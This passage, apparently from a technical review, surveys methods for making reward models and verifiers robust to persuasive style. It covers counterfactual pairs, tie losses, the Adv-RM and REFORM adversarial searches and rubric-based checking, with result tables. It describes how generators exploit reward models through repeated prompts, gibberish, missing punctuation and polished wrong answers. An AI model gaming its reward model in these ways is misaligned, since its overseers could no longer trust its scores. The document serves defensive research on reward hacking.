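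Suppose a verifier adds $c$ points when a solution is right and $k$ points when its style is persuasive. If persuasive errors only ever face plain right answers, the comparison loss is $-\log\sigma(c-k)$. Lowering $k$ by one point then helps exactly as much as raising $c$ by one point, and distrusting a style is much easier to learn than finding a flaw. With all four right-wrong comparisons, the loss becomes

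$$L = -2\log\sigma(c) - \log\sigma(c+k) - \log\sigma(c-k)$$

For any $c$, the loss is smallest when $k=0$. A verifier that only penalizes the style, with $c=0$ and $k=-3$, has a loss of 4.48, which is worse than the 2.77 from giving every solution the same score. A verifier that finds the flaw, with $c=3$ and $k=0$, has a loss of 0.19.

One set of four isn't enough, because the verifier could learn to treat the word "cancel" as a sign of an error. The data also needs problems in which the changes really cancel.

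Language models can write most of the partners. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) prompts a strong model to correct the mathematics in a draft while keeping its style. The prompt was meant to produce solutions that small models could learn from, but it could also turn a persuasive wrong solution into a persuasive right one. To make the plain versions, developers could use the edits from *DynaCF*, in which Liu and colleagues removed greetings, headings and stock introductions but kept the equations, steps and final answers.

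If the edited copy in a training pair is always the worse one, or always the better one, a verifier could learn to detect editing instead of finding the flaw. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the edited copy is always worse than the original and differs from it in one declared property. In *Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the edited copy is always better, because each pair consists of a model's mistaken step and a verified correction. Mixing the two kinds of pair removes editing as a cue.

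The pairs of corrected steps also show that such data can be narrow. Misread numbers made up under 5 per cent of the geometry pairs used in training, but 57 per cent of the pairs from another dataset that the researchers kept for testing.

Pairs are also useful for scoring a verifier. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) pairs two questions about the same picture, such as whether it contains a white drape and whether it contains a purple one, and gives credit only if a model answers both correctly. A model that always says yes gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. A verifier that rejected both persuasive coat solutions would likewise get no credit.

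None of the experiments below trained a verifier on all four versions, so each allows only some of the comparisons. The missing comparisons help explain the results.

### Adding a bad style to losing answers

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of existing answers with one feature changed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used it to reduce reward models' preference for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

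They first measured the problem with 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Reward models chose between the two rewrites, so any trace of GPT-4o's writing should have been in both. People judged the same pairs, and on average the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time.

To retrain four reward models, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer only. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

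| Feature | How often models preferred the exaggerated version | How often models disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The models' preference for each feature weakened, including those they had not overrated. This brought them closer to people on vagueness and jargon, and both improvements are statistically clear. The gap may have widened on structure and sycophancy, but those changes are not statistically clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the wider gaps as overcorrection, because the models' original preference was about as strong as people's for structure and weaker for sycophancy.

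This could happen because each training pair contains an ordinary good answer and a bad answer full of jargon, never the reverse. Distrusting the style therefore lowers the loss as much as judging the content. GPT-4o also rewrote only the rejected answers, so the label could be inferred from its writing in training, though not in the test.

Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of ordinary comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, hardly changed after training on one feature and fell by about 0.9 per cent after training on length, jargon and vagueness together. Bharadwaj and colleagues call RewardBench a coarse measure. Neither it nor their own test varied style and correctness independently, so a reward model that had started to reject correct, jargon-filled answers could have passed both.

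For a verifier of correctness, the natural fix is to add the same jargon to the preferred answer and keep it preferred over the plain rejected one. Combined with the pairs where the rejected answer has the jargon, these pairs would keep the verifier from learning to favor or penalize jargon, leaving it to judge the content.

### Changing the content and declaring ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) changes the content of answers instead of their style. Its method, CROME, has a language model list the qualities that should decide between two answers, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The model then worsens one quality of a good answer or improves one quality of a bad answer, and each edited copy forms a pair with its original. Since the edited copy is sometimes better and sometimes worse, signs of editing don't reveal which answer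 is labeled as better.

CROME also uses pairs that the reward model should score equally. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest when $\Delta=0$. The researchers tried three ways of making ties:

- They attached two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither answered it.
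- They rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style.
- They paraphrased an answer and paired it with the original.

In the coat example, the second method would correct the mathematics in the persuasive $80 solution, keep its confident tone, and label it as tied with a plain solution that reaches $75. This method comes closest to supplying the persuasive right answer. But if the rewriting model leaves the mistake in place, the verifier learns from the tie that a flawed solution is as good as a sound one. In mathematics, an answer key could catch most of these failures.

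Pairing existing answers with an unrelated question avoids having to rewrite them. Improving an answer often makes it longer, so even a carefully made pair can teach a reward model to favour length. Under an unrelated question, the two answers still differ in length but the better content no longer matters, so labelling them a tie trains the model not to reward length by itself. However, the model could learn these ties by detecting that both answers are off-topic and giving them the same low score. It could then still prefer length or polish when the answers fit the question.

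The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained with the usual comparison loss. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers taken from other questions.

| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
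| CROME | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Compared with normal training, CROME lowered the score on ordinary chat by one point and raised the scores in every other category. It leads RRM overall only because of safety; without that category, RRM would be about a point ahead. RRM also did better on Chat-Hard, the deliberately difficult chat comparisons. In a version where the reward model is given both answers together, CROME beat RRM in all four categories, by 7.1 points on reasoning.

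Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on reWordBench, which changes the surface of a comparison without changing its meaning, for instance by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The version of CROME that reads both answers together was more accurate than the other models on 21 of 23 kinds of change and led by up to 9.1 points overall. reWordBench is more demanding than RewardBench because it varies style while the correct verdict stays fixed. But the results give only one accuracy for each kind of change, so they don't show separately how the models treated polished right answers and polished wrong ones.

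Every version trained with ties did better than one trained only on changes to content. Ties from unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while ties that matched the content gave the best results on reWordBench, 12.5 per cent above RRM. This is consistent with off-topic ties doing less to change how a model treats style in relevant answers, though the comparison doesn't test this directly.

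### Searching for the reward model's own mistakes

The previous methods require someone to name a feature of style or content to change. A search can instead start from the reward model's scores and look for answers it misjudges. These answers are hard to label because the reward model has, by definition, got them wrong.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model to find likely mistakes. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a generator with this reward:

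$$r = \begin{cases} R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the score from the other reward model, and $T$ is the average $R_1$ of an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. $C$ is large enough that falling below $T$ is always worse than staying above it. The generator therefore searches for answers with a high $R_1$ and a very low $R_2$.

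Bukharin and colleagues labelled every answer from a successful attack "rejected" without having anyone read it, and paired it with an ordinary answer that scored above average. They justified the label by how often the attack produced worse answers. For three large public reward models, human judges agreed that the attack's answer was worse in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of cases, from about 50 pairs each. If the training data were similar, up to a fifth of the labels could be wrong or arbitrary. But the reward models they trained were smaller than these, and in a simulated setting the attack almost always succeeded.

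The answers it found were strange rather than persuasive. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. This follows from how the generator was rewarded. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so an error that raised both reward models' scores by one point would lower the generator's reward by 7 to 11 points. The search therefore avoids mistakes that would convince both models. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that they miss answers that every reward model overrates, and say the field needs better ways to detect unusual answers.

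Retraining with about 1,000 finds added to the data still let a reward model guide reinforcement learning for two to three times as many steps before the quality of the answers declined. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent, rising 1.3 points on reasoning but falling 1.1 on ordinary chat. Adding many more finds made the trained models worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety.

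None of these tests varied style and correctness independently. The ordinary and adversarial answers also came from different generators, so the reward model could have learned to recognise the generator that wrote the adversarial answers.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for good responses that a reward model scores too low and bad responses that it scores too high. Their method, REFORM, uses one model trained to follow people's preferences and another trained on the same preferences reversed. Each model chooses every token from its five most likely options. The first picks tokens that lower the reward model's score, and the second picks tokens that raise it. A fluency term discourages incoherent text.

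REFORM labels each answer by which model wrote it, counting anything from the first model as good and anything from the second as bad. It then keeps the answers that reverse the reward model's original ranking. These include good answers with unfairly low scores, a kind of hard positive that the other search never looks for. In one example, someone asks what to put in a person's shampoo as a prank. REFORM found a garbled but harmless refusal that scored −3.56, while an answer suggesting dirt or cat litter scored 0.73.

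This way of labelling suits harmlessness better than mathematics. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will usually still refuse when someone steers its wording, but a model that is good at mathematics may make a mistake when steered towards low-scoring steps, so a verifier's developer would need to check each step found this way by calculation or against an answer key.

Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only 5 per cent of the training pairs. They then tested whether the reward model still ranked good answers first after a language model had altered them by making them wordier, repeating phrases, misspelling words or putting words in capitals. Their method, REFORM, reduced the average damage to the rankings, although capitals became slightly more harmful. These tests did not cover bad answers with polished writing.

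Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the losses amount to about three and nine pairs. Accuracy fell much more when the researchers continued training a finished reward model on the new examples alone. It dropped to 51.5 per cent on the second dataset, barely better than guessing. To preserve accuracy on unaltered pairs, they had to train from scratch on the old and new data together.

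### Keeping the tone away from the verdict

A developer can also limit what a persuasive answer can influence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged answers to questions about images on separate criteria. Where a criterion had an exact answer, a language model extracted the value stated in the response, and a program compared it with the correct one. The language model never saw the correct value, so it couldn't copy that value. A judge assessed the remaining criteria using a reference text but not the image.

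For the persuasive coat solution, the model would extract $80 and the program would compare it with $75, so the confident prose would not affect the result. This removes the style shortcut for that criterion, but it doesn't find the flaw. It also requires a known answer, which a verifier of new work won't have.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, divided equally among four kinds. Some discussed the problem without giving a final answer, some were fluent and authoritative but off-topic, and some followed the right format but gave a plausible wrong answer. The rest were adversarial, using tricks such as invented technical terms or elaborate formulas that supposedly simplified to the correct result. The table shows how often the system wrongly gave credit.

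| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Off-topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Without the program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly differs, so a standard test would not have shown the benefit. With 250 responses of each kind, some of the gaps could be due to chance, but removing the program raised all four error rates. Yu and colleagues argue that even modest differences matter in reinforcement learning.

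The full system's weak point is extraction. On the adversarial responses, it wrongly gave credit on 21.4 per cent of the criteria it checked by program, compared with 13.7 per cent of those it left to the judge. When a response describes the correct option without naming it, the extractor can fill in the answer itself.

The judge's training data came from ordinary responses, so the judge couldn't have learned to recognise whoever wrote the bad ones. But the test contains no correct answers rewritten in the same authoritative style, so it measures how often the judge accepts persuasive errors but not whether it also rejects persuasive correct answers.

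### When style is part of the argument

Every crossed design assumes that developers can change style without changing correctness, which isn't always possible. Suppose a solution to the coat problem says only that "allowing for both changes, the price comes to $75". The sentence is smooth and the answer is right, but the reasoning is missing. This vagueness is a matter of style if the verifier checks only final answers, but it is a gap if the verifier checks proofs. Correct proofs with a vague crucial step hardly exist, so developers can't fill that cell of the design, and a proof verifier that marks down vagueness isn't taking a shortcut.

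The results in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* fit this view. When the reward models favored vague answers less, their judgments matched people's much more often, as expected if vagueness is partly a real fault. Length can likewise be a fault or a virtue, since a longer solution may include a necessary step or only padding.

Liu and colleagues handled the problem in *DynaCF* with detailed rules. For example, when they stripped comments from code, they kept any that contained warnings or described special cases. Such rules help, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as content. For step-by-step solutions, it may be safer to give vague steps their own label and leave them out of the style comparisons.

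### Cues that survive the repair

Balancing length, headings and confident wording doesn't remove a cue that nobody has noticed. Srivastava and colleagues say CROME doesn't need a list of irrelevant features, because it changes only the qualities that matter and relies on ties for the rest. They also prove, for a simplified model, that the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. But the proof assumes that the edits are perfect and that changing an answer's content never changes its style, though they say elsewhere that it can. They leave open how well CROME would work on entirely new kinds of cue.

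Rewriting can also add a cue, the style of the model that did the rewriting. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how closely reward models' rankings followed the typical style of particular language models. Style explained only about 1 per cent of the variation on average, but 4 to 16 per cent for some individual models.

Rewriting both members of a pair, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did in their test, removes the simplest version of this cue. Developers can then check what remains in two ways that *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes for its artificial pairs. They can train a classifier on style alone, and they can paraphrase the answers and see whether reward models still prefer the same ones. These checks, like the classifier that Kirchner and colleagues used to tell their provers apart, can reveal a trace but can't prove that there is none.

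Even a rare leftover cue can matter because it causes the kind of repeatable error that Gupta and Joshi warn about, so a trained adversary may find a new weakness after each repair.

Bukharin and colleagues report that their attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining. This is encouraging, but it shows that one search method could find no more weaknesses, and the method was poor at finding errors that fool both reward models. Their approach takes about three times as much computing as ordinary training, which they consider worthwhile for the added robustness. Pathmanathan and Huang claim less for REFORM. They say that no search through possible texts can cover every failure, and that a guarantee would probably have to apply to a model's internal representation of an answer, where many wordings of the same idea might lie close together.
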